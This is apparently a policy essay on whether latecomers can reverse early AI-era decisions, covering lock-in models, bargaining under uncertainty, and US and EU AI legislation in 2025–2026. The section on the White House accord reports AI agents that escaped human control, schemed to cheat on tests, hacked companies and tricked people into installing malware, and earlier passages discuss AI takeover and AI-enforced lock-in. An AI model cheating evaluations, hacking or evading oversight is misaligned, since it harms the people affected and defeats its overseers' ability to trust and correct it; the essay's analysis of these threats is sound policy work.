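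Early choices may also stick because people build on them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which examines congressional hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who thought that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new and lose it as equipment, investment and habits form around their first choices. Fast growth weakens the part of this argument about equipment. If an economy grows a hundredfold after a decision, whatever people built beforehand is at most 1 per cent of what exists later. But a technical standard or a law can apply to everything people build afterwards.

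AI could also speed up deliberation. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to provide forecasts and policy advice, and to help rivals negotiate. AI delegates could exchange their clients' secrets, report only the deal they reached, and forget the rest. If AI shortened ten years of talks to one, a latecomer would have about as many chances to reopen a question, relative to the pace of change, as it has today. But people would still have to approve the deal, and officials often choose advisers for their loyalty. Faster talks would also do little about a veto, because lack of time is not why veto holders such as the permanent members of the Security Council refuse to share their privileges.

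### Windows that close early

One proposal is to wait until AI is far more capable than people and then ask it to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some tasks, such as searching for new drugs, but think that some opportunities will disappear before such AI exists. For example, if a small group uses earlier AI to seize a country, the group will also control the later AI that might have restored the balance of power.

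Precedents are another reason to act early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and point out that the previous significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. That is weak evidence that the next will last as long, because few countries could have exploited the resources of the Moon or asteroids during that time, so countries had little reason to fight over the rules.

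The argument about who holds office is more convincing. Political terms usually last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. A leader who starts a four-year term just as a three-year transition begins would normally stay in office throughout. Voters could choose someone else afterwards, but that leader would already have made the decisions.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes how governments may lose the power to impose the best rule for a technology by the time they know what it is. Regulators learn about a technology's harms mainly by seeing people use it, so they learn more as the industry grows. But growth also brings the industry money, jobs and public sympathy, which it can use to block rules it dislikes. Callander cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

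Faster growth speeds up both regulators' learning and the industry's lobbying, so it does not by itself decide who wins. The danger comes from steps that take a fixed time, such as passing a law. Suppose regulators know enough to write a good rule once the industry reaches a size of 40, and the industry can block any rule once it reaches 60. If passing a law takes one year, the legislature can act in time when the industry takes two years to grow from 40 to 60, but not when it takes two months, even though regulators have learned the same amount in both cases.

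Callander gives a verbal argument and does not measure how quickly companies turn size into political power. Baumgartner and colleagues' study of Washington lobbying suggests that size alone may not be enough to gain political power, but a new industry with few rules has the easier task of defending the status quo.

The first companies in a market also tend to be the first to get involved in politics, and can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Callander expects later companies to copy the early approach to protect themselves against such standards, which leaves other approaches untested. A latecomer with a different and better product might then fail even if it had as much money as the early companies.

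One of Callander's remedies is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes powerful. Legislative rules such as supermajority requirements would protect the agency from political pressure. This remedy works only if early decisions are hard to reverse, so it could also hinder latecomers who have good reason to change the agency's rules. Callander also proposes keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with many jobs and a popular message. This separation would leave later governments freer to change course, but someone would have to draw the boundaries while the industry was still weak.

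### When the latecomer never catches up

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple model of how a small lead can grow even if nobody tries to hold back the follower. Suppose an economy's size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *t*², so that its growth rate keeps rising. Group A follows the same path as group B but is always one period ahead. The ratio of their sizes is then

*e*^((*t* + 1)²) / *e*^(*t*²) = *e*^(2*t* + 1).

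A is about 2.7 times as large as B at the start, 20 times as large after one period and 150 times as large after two. The ratio rises because growth accelerates. If both economies grew at a constant rate instead, with size *e*^*t*, A would stay 2.7 times as large.

B still reaches every size that A reached, one period later. If growth eventually slows as both approach the same ceiling, B will catch up. The gap is permanent only if growth never ends or A uses its temporary lead to take what B would need later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the ceiling to be very high, so the gap could become enormous before it began to close. They also list ways to make the lead last, such as buying up scarce minerals and the best sites for power generation, filing very broad patents, or shaping regulation.

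Imitation can shrink the gap too. If B is *c* periods behind A, the ratio of A's size to B's is *e*^(2*c*(*t* + 1) − *c*²). Suppose B copies A's methods and cuts its delay from one period to half a period by *t* = 2. A is then about 16 times as large as B, instead of about 150 times. The ratio was about 20 at *t* = 1, so a follower that learns quickly enough can gain ground even while growth accelerates. If its delay shrinks too slowly, the ratio will keep growing.

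Sytsma's (2026) *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates this contest in more detail. A leading bloc and a following bloc differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Imitation and other forces tend to close the gaps. The leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead, and each simulation covers twenty years. Sytsma assumes that AI can do all the work people do, is reliable and stays under human control.

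Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. In about 21 per cent of them, the blocs were on course to become equal again. In 51 per cent, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. In the other 28 per cent, the model's conditions for a widening gap held, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

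These percentages depend on which parameter values Sytsma considered possible, so they are not forecasts. The most important parameter determines whether a lead in AI quality widens or shrinks by itself. For each simulation, Sytsma drew its value at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely. Sytsma therefore assumed that a lead would widen by itself in about five in eight simulations. Roughly 78 per cent of those simulations ended in a hundredfold income gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of the others.

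The upper limit of that range depends on a guess about how much rivals can copy. Sytsma assumes that if AI speeds up the leader's software research, a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage after rivals have copied what they can. If rivals could copy all of it, this source of a self-reinforcing lead would disappear. The model also holds its parameters constant for all twenty years, so nothing limits how far a self-reinforcing lead can grow in that time.

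Sytsma then tests two responses a follower could make once the leader's income is five times its own. The first restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The second uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to limit where the leader can sell its AI. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within the twenty years.

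| Follower's response | If the lead in AI quality feeds on itself | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strong restrictions on chips and infrastructure | 12% | 93% |
| Moderate restrictions on chips and infrastructure | 6% | 68% |
| Strong limits on the leader's markets | 1% | 19% |
| Moderate limits on the leader's markets | 1% | 15% |

Acting earlier helps, but even strong restrictions prevented only about a quarter of hundredfold gaps when a lead in AI quality reinforced itself. Restrictions prevented a larger share when there was no such lead, but that result rests on only about 80 simulations, because few hundredfold gaps arose in those cases.

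With a gap this large, the follower could not afford most remedies. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on computing hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of that spending. But Sytsma does not claim that the advantage must be permanent or that the leader could force others to obey. The follower might still have a veto or nuclear weapons, which the model leaves out.

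### Deals before the winner is known

If a follower may never catch up, it should try to bargain while either side could still win. Fin Moorhouse works out what such a deal might be worth in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). He imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. They could instead agree in advance to take 5,000 units each.

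Moorhouse assumes that each side's satisfaction depends on the logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 adds as much satisfaction as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 unit is then only as good as having 100 units for certain. In base 10, the logarithms of 10,000 and 1 are 4 and 0, which average to 2, the logarithm of 100. Both sides therefore greatly prefer a guaranteed 5,000 units to the gamble.

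If both sides are equally likely to win, each needs only 100 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 to divide as they like. That surplus shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal, in units | Smallest share the favourite would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 1% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 40% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 63% |
| 99% | 879 | 91% |

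Moorhouse shows that waiting to make a deal reduces the expected surplus, even when one side is already ahead. For example, if the two sides are equally likely to win today, but one of them, nobody knows which, will have a 90 per cent chance of winning by next year, waiting until then reduces the expected surplus from 9,800 to 6,016. The favourite may want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now. After one side wins, it has no reason to share. He concludes that if these deals aren't made early, they won't be made at all.

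The size of the gain depends heavily on attitudes to risk. If satisfaction rose with the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units instead of 100. If it rose proportionally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units, and both sides would narrowly prefer to compete. A government that cared mainly about ruling the world might value second place even less than these formulas imply.

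Moorhouse also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. With his logarithmic formula, moderate overconfidence would not prevent a deal. If each side thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would accept as little as 40 per cent of the total, so they could split it equally. But if each thought it had a 95 per cent chance, each would demand at least 63 per cent, and no division could satisfy both.

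Enforcement is the larger difficulty, since a side that was about to win could gain by breaking its promise. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, give AI systems the power to punish a breach, or build a joint force to uphold the agreement. Growing at the same pace works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of these methods would work, but is more hopeful than not. According to Acemoglu, many deals over political power never happen because the parties can't make believable promises. If one of these methods worked, AI could make such promises possible.

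Another of his examples concerns moral uncertainty rather than one side falling behind. Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. There is a 10 per cent chance that a moral theory is true, and if it is, Ava thinks each unit can do a hundred times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Before anyone knows whether the theory is true, Ben can promise Ava all his units if it is, in return for 6 of hers if it is false. Ava's expected result, by her own measure, rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's, by his, rises from 50 to 50.4.

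They can't make this deal after the answer is known. If the theory is true, Ben has no reason to give up his units, and if it is false, Ava has no reason to give Ben anything. Their resources were equal throughout, so equality does not always bring back a missed opportunity. But the example involves a deal that nobody made, so it is little evidence of whether a latecomer can undo a decision that others did make.

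An early deal can also create new latecomers. If the United States and China divided future resources, every other country would face a settlement it had no part in writing. Moorhouse argues that voluntary deals help the parties and hurt nobody else. That would be true if one power would otherwise take everything, but not if other countries would have gained a share by waiting.

People may also sell too soon. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. To prevent something similar, Moorhouse suggests testing whether people understand a deal, letting a court or a later AI cancel badly judged deals, or letting each person stake no more than perhaps 10 per cent of their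 future resources.

### When equality comes too late

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill uses the idea of lock-in, following a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, to describe decisions that could last after a group catches up. He stresses that a locked-in feature of the world can still change, because the definition requires only that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. For example, if it became clear that one country would dominate the world, much of the future might be locked in even if that country's policies kept changing.

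MacAskill expects some political arrangements to last much longer once AI can enforce them. He imagines a government that controls the whole world and wants to preserve its constitution forever. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds its military and police robots to obey. It keeps copies of the system in several places. As the system learns and changes, the government can reload the original version to check whether the new one still has the same goals.

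This would remove a common route to reversal. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials, who could change sides. A latecomer with plenty of money or popular support could hope to win them over, but neither would sway robots with fixed loyalties. The latecomer could then own as much as the founders and still have no way to change the constitution.

The argument requires developers to give an AI system a complicated goal and be sure that the goal will never drift. It also requires someone to gain control of nearly all armed force first. Two countries could set up an AI-enforced treaty without a world government, but each would have to verify that the other's military systems obeyed it. A founder with these tools could also use them to protect latecomers. For example, a constitution might promise a new group a vote once it reached a certain size, and AI enforcement would make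 it much harder for the founders to break that promise. The outcome depends on whether the people who write the constitution include a way to change it, and latecomers would not be there to ask for one.

A group might be able to turn temporary power into permanent power. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing seven steps, which span 1,270 years, is about 48 per cent. For ten steps, which span 10,230 years, it is about 35 per cent. The chance keeps falling towards zero unless each step is more reliable than the last. But even a regime that eventually fell could shut out latecomers for a thousand years.

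MacAskill's critics can point out that history has rarely worked this way, and the median national constitution has lasted only 19 years. He replies that the usual causes of change may disappear. Rulers might live indefinitely, choose the values of later generations, and face no foreign rivals or disruptive inventions. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. This is a personal estimate, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against.

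### Who gets the stars

Space may be the hardest place for a latecomer to catch up. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that claimed energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system could become far richer than all the others without attacking anyone. If it did, latecomers would never catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this expansion to that of Russia, which used better military technology to increase its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900.

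Even if two countries ended up with equal resources at home, one of them could already have claimed every star within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun produces in a minute. Each probe would carry the information and machinery needed to start a new settlement.

A rival that launched a year later could not arrive first at any star within about 99 light years, because nothing travels faster than light. Beyond that distance, faster probes could overtake the leader's. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, they would pull ahead after about 110 light years, although each would need about three and a half times as much energy. The rival would therefore lose the nearby stars but could still reach distant ones first, unless the leader also sent faster probes.

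Reaching a star system first would matter less if later arrivals could conquer it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think defenders would probably have the advantage, because attackers would have to cross huge distances and defenders could surround a system with dust that would destroy fast-moving ships. But they know of no standard analysis of the question, and popular accounts of interstellar war often assume that attackers would have the advantage, so their view is a weak basis for predicting who would control the stars for billions of years.

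Governments could also allocate stars by rule. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the groups with the most power when settlement began would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Governments could also give every citizen an equal claim, although people might sell their claims as cheaply as Russians sold their privatisation vouchers.

Latecomers' chances of recovering would depend partly on whether owners could sell what they own. The United States auctions licences to use radio frequencies, and companies regularly resell them, so a company that becomes rich later can still buy one. But it has to pay the current owner, and an owner who wants power more than money may refuse to sell.

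### A personal AI for everyone

Some researchers hope to keep people from falling behind by giving each person a loyal AI representative. Jan Kulveit, who has written about how people might gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy and government, doubts that this would be enough. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he points out that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford to run much more powerful ones.

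Companies already hire better lawyers than most people can afford, but both sides still depend on human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes win. Kulveit thinks an individual would be much less likely to win with a cheap AI model against an expensive one with far more computing power.

Equal computing power would not solve the problem either. A company can design its AI systems to share information and pursue one plan, while personal representatives work for people who want different things. Millions of people might therefore have as much AI in total as a large company and still lose to it. This part of the argument is most relevant to a latecomer that has caught up, because it explains how two sides with equal resources can have unequal power. Scattered populations already face this problem when they try to bargain with organised elites.

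A commenter replied that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Another proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and let them all debate in a giant parliament. That would remove the difference in computing power, but someone would still have to write the parliament's rules and decide what it discussed. Kulveit thinks people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. His group tried to study bargaining between AI systems of different ability but had to cut almost all of the work for lack of money, so he offers no experimental results on how large the disadvantage would be.

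Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is more optimistic about representatives. He expects people who own or run organisations to ask their AI advisers how a proposed change would affect their own power. If an adviser warned that a change would leave them powerless, they could reject it in time. This works only if the advisers are honest and people listen to them. An organisation that stops to consult its owners could also lose to a competitor that lets its AI act at once.

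Tom Davidson makes a related argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He thinks people could respond to gradual problems as they appeared, with a better understanding of them and help from powerful AI. With a coup or an AI takeover, he thinks it might be too late to respond by the time anyone noticed. He also expects coordination to be fairly easy because only a few governments and companies would lead in AI.

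These replies are more reassuring for people who already have power. Davidson doubts that presidents and chief executives would lose control if their AI systems were loyal, but he accepts that wealth and power could become concentrated in a few hands. A company's owners can vote against a plan if they are accurately warned that it would disempower them, but a group with no shares, vote or seat in the negotiations could receive the same warning and be unable to act on it.

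### Delay and expiry dates

If early decisions are hard to undo, one remedy is to postpone them. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes delaying the large-scale use of space resources and the settlement of other star systems. Countries could agree to restrictions that take effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks this requirement might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon.

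Postponing the decision is not enough if people can still act in the meantime. If countries discuss how to allocate stars but nobody forbids launches, the stars go to whoever reaches them first when the talks fail. A moratorium on launches would change this default outcome, so that a country gained nothing by prolonging the talks until it was ready to launch. States without the means to use a resource can sometimes win protection for their share of it, at least in a body where nobody has a veto, as they did with the reserved satellite positions of 1988.

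MacAskill would also like to slow the intelligence explosion as a whole. Each country has a reason to cheat on a slowdown, since a short burst of fast progress might put it ahead. He is fairly hopeful because leaders who are already powerful would have a lot to lose from sudden upheaval, and because spying would probably reveal cheating early enough for others to respond. One of his suggestions is to let a single country or alliance build a large enough lead that it could slow down without falling behind. That might give people more time to think, but it would make it harder for others to catch up, and latecomers would have to trust the frontrunner's promise to share.

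His other main remedy is to make commitments explicitly temporary, so that major laws and institutions would lapse after a set period unless the parties renewed them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

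An agreement of a length that suits ordinary politics could last far too long in a fast transition. If progress were ten times as fast as usual, a 20-year agreement would span two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that an agreement could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of after a fixed number of years. Its length would then keep pace with technology, but governments might have only a few months to negotiate a replacement.

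When a rule expires, latecomers benefit only if they would be better off without it. Others would have a new chance to bargain if a law that gave one group control of space resources lapsed, but if a ban on seizing those resources lapsed, the strongest country could take them. Probes that have already left would also not come back when a rule expired, and an army of robots loyal to one side would still exist.

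Moorhouse identifies another weakness, which is that if one side is much stronger when an agreement expires, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the weaker side will lose much of the protection an early deal was supposed to give. Both sides might even race to become stronger before the deadline. A latecomer should therefore prefer a short agreement if it expects to catch up and a long one if it fears falling further behind, but in the middle of a fast transition it may not know which to expect.

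Delay also conflicts with the case for early deals, because waiting brings better information but removes the uncertainty that makes some bargains possible. Moorhouse's limits on how much anyone can stake are one compromise. He also suggests that early deals could settle only who owns future resources and leave how to use them for later. The United States and China could then promise each other a share before either had won, without deciding what kind of society to build with it. Other countries would still need a way to claim a share.

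## AI rule-making in 2025 and 2026

Since mid-2025, governments, voters and AI companies have made several decisions about AI. For most of them, it is fairly clear who could propose, who could block, and what would have happened without agreement. None of them yet shows that an early decision is irreversible. The oldest rules involved date only from 2024, and legislators have already rewritten or postponed two of them.

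### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Republican leaders had put this moratorium in the same bill as tax cuts that President Trump wanted to sign by 4 July. If the Senate had held only a single vote on the whole bill, a senator who wanted to vote against the moratorium would have had to vote against the tax cuts too.

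Senate procedure removed that advantage, because any senator can offer floor amendments to a budget bill of this kind. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had worked on a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, but then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium three days later.

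Large technology companies and investors had lobbied for the moratorium, so the side with more money lost. But the industry was divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the measure, and its opponents also included governors and attorneys general from both parties. The reversion point also helped the opponents, because state laws would stay in force if the Senate agreed on nothing. The margin overstates how many senators objected, because once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

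Its supporters kept trying. They failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and Trump then turned to powers that he could use without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the attempts that followed:

- **11 December 2025.** An executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.
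- **20 March 2026.** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **1 July 2026.** The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state law this way. The courts have not yet settled the question.

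Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but legislators might have rewritten the original law without any pressure from Washington. They had already postponed it once, and Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it.

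In Congress, proposals to preempt state laws (override them with federal law) became weaker. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

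In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers the most advanced models. Rep. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. On 19 November Trahan published a revision that would override state laws only if they protect people less than the federal bill does, so states could keep stronger ones.

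California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. They require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws stay in force if Congress fails to agree, so they are now the reversion point, or default outcome, in federal negotiations on frontier AI. The three state legislatures have far less money than the companies they regulate, but they set this default by acting before Congress did.

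Congress can still override state AI laws with an ordinary statute, and no state can veto it. The survival of these laws so far is evidence that Congress is deadlocked, not that the states are protected.

### Europe postpones its own rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would have until August 2028.

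Only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can amend a proposal, and both must agree before it becomes law. If they had not agreed in time, the duties would have applied on the original date, even though the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

That fallback pressured even legislators who liked the duties, much as a low fallback budget pressured Oregon's voters. But the Commission had a weaker position than Oregon's school officials, because legislators could change its text. The Commission wanted the duties' start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council accepted the postponement but insisted on fixed dates.

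Large technology companies had pressed for a delay, and consumer and digital-rights groups had opposed one, so the richer side got most of what it wanted. Money is one plausible explanation, but several governments also wanted more time, and the missing standards would have been a problem regardless of who was lobbying.

The EU rewrote the timetable of its AI law before the main duties had begun to apply, which counts against the idea that the first rule adopted will last. But the procedure now favors the new dates, because they cannot change without a proposal from the Commission. Companies that want another postponement and citizens who want the old date back would both have to persuade it to make one.

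### A one-page accord

By September 2026, American politicians were under pressure to respond to AI systems that had escaped human control. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, mentions AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. On 15 September, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, announced that he and Trump were summoning the industry's leaders to the White House. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Johnson told reporters that the companies could police themselves and did not need the government to slow them down.

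Two weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact, which Trump called "morally binding", with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

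The White House chose the date and the guests. Each company could refuse to sign, and the existing mix of state laws and executive powers would then have continued. Congress, the states and the public had no vote. The best way to judge who won is to compare the accord with a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other groups addressed to the Senate on 16 September (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that left stronger state laws alone. The accord provides for voluntary audits, leaves the standards to the companies, and does not touch state laws.

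These terms suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation, though several of the signatories said they wanted more of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a case for regulating frontier AI. Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". Trump and Johnson had opposed binding rules before the talks began, so their views may have shaped the result as much as the industry's money did.

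The accord set no dates. Those came on 3 December, after the companies met a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies, with SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
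| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The promises remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no completed audit a year later.

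The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so it leaves Congress free to go further. It could make a bill less likely, because legislators satisfied with voluntary audits have less reason to pass one. It could also make a bill easier to pass, since a company that already employs an auditor would lose little from a law that required it to have one.

Some scholars think governments gave up much of their influence years earlier. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the internet, which grew out of a Defense Department network that linked four university computers in 1969. When private firms moved in during the 1990s, the internet's protocols were still public. With AI, private firms built the foundations before governance was on the agenda. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024. Kim argues that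 governments therefore lack influence over the technology and knowledge of where it is going.

The point about knowledge is persuasive, and it explains why so many of these proposals are about audits and reports. The point about influence is weaker. Axios reported in July that the US government had intervened twice in the preceding weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models it had not built. Kim also gives a counterexample from the 1990s, when governments did not try to match the biotechnology companies but still decided which genetically modified organisms could enter the food supply and who had to prove them safe.

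### Did September open a policy window?

Attention to AI surged in September 2026, but no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, although eleven had cleared committee over the summer, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week.

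The obstacle was the Senate calendar, and the people who controlled it disagreed about AI legislation. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, thought guardrails for frontier models made sense (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). He was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. His deputy, John Barrasso, doubted that any AI measure would get a vote during that work period. Trump called the fears a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

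Senators who did not control the calendar tried other ways to get their AI bills considered. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that the companies would control. That procedure saves time, but a single objection stops it. Kennedy saw no chance of a broader AI bill before the November elections and little chance afterwards. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut".

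In October, legislators began to contest which bill would be the alternative to doing nothing. Many Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks between the election and the new Congress to pass a bill of their choice. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Democrats put forward rival plans to keep support from building for the FRONTIER Act and the Thune–Klobuchar bill. Democratic leaders also resented Trahan for proposing her plan without going through them. In theory, rival plans weaken an agenda-setter, whose power depends on voters having no other proposal to choose. Hashim and Irwin expected none of the plans to pass in 2026.

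By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
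| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Standards set by the government |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause others. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Callander worries about this kind of fixed delay. The draft partly addresses the problem by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

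The proposals were stronger in December than in July. The public attention in September may explain the change, as may other events that fit the timing equally well. The failures of AI systems over the summer could have caused both the public alarm and the tougher bills. Much of the work was also under way before September. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, had signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Democrats then won control of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Sponsors who expect to set the agenda in January have good reason to write more ambitious bills, regardless of the public attention in September.

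The accord more plausibly resulted from the surge. Johnson announced the White House meeting while answering questions about the warnings, and the companies signed two weeks later. Basu calls it Washington's response to the safety failures. But nobody had been blocking voluntary promises, so the companies could make them without one of Kingdon's policy windows. No window had opened for binding federal rules by early December.

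A window for AI legislation may open in January, when Democrats take over the committees and decide which bills reach the floor. Maria Cantwell, who wants constant government oversight of frontier models, would be in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Democrats will then control the agenda, but Republicans and Trump will still be able to block most bills. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes unless two thirds of both chambers vote to override him.

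### Data centres on the ballot

On the day of the congressional elections, many towns also voted on various restrictions on building data centres, which house AI hardware. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

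Of all these cases, this is the clearest defeat for the side with more money. Once a ballot measure qualifies, it goes straight to the voters, and no committee chair or party leader can keep it from a vote. It also has a fixed date and a clear result. The same industry did much better in Washington and Brussels, where a few officials decided which proposals were considered.

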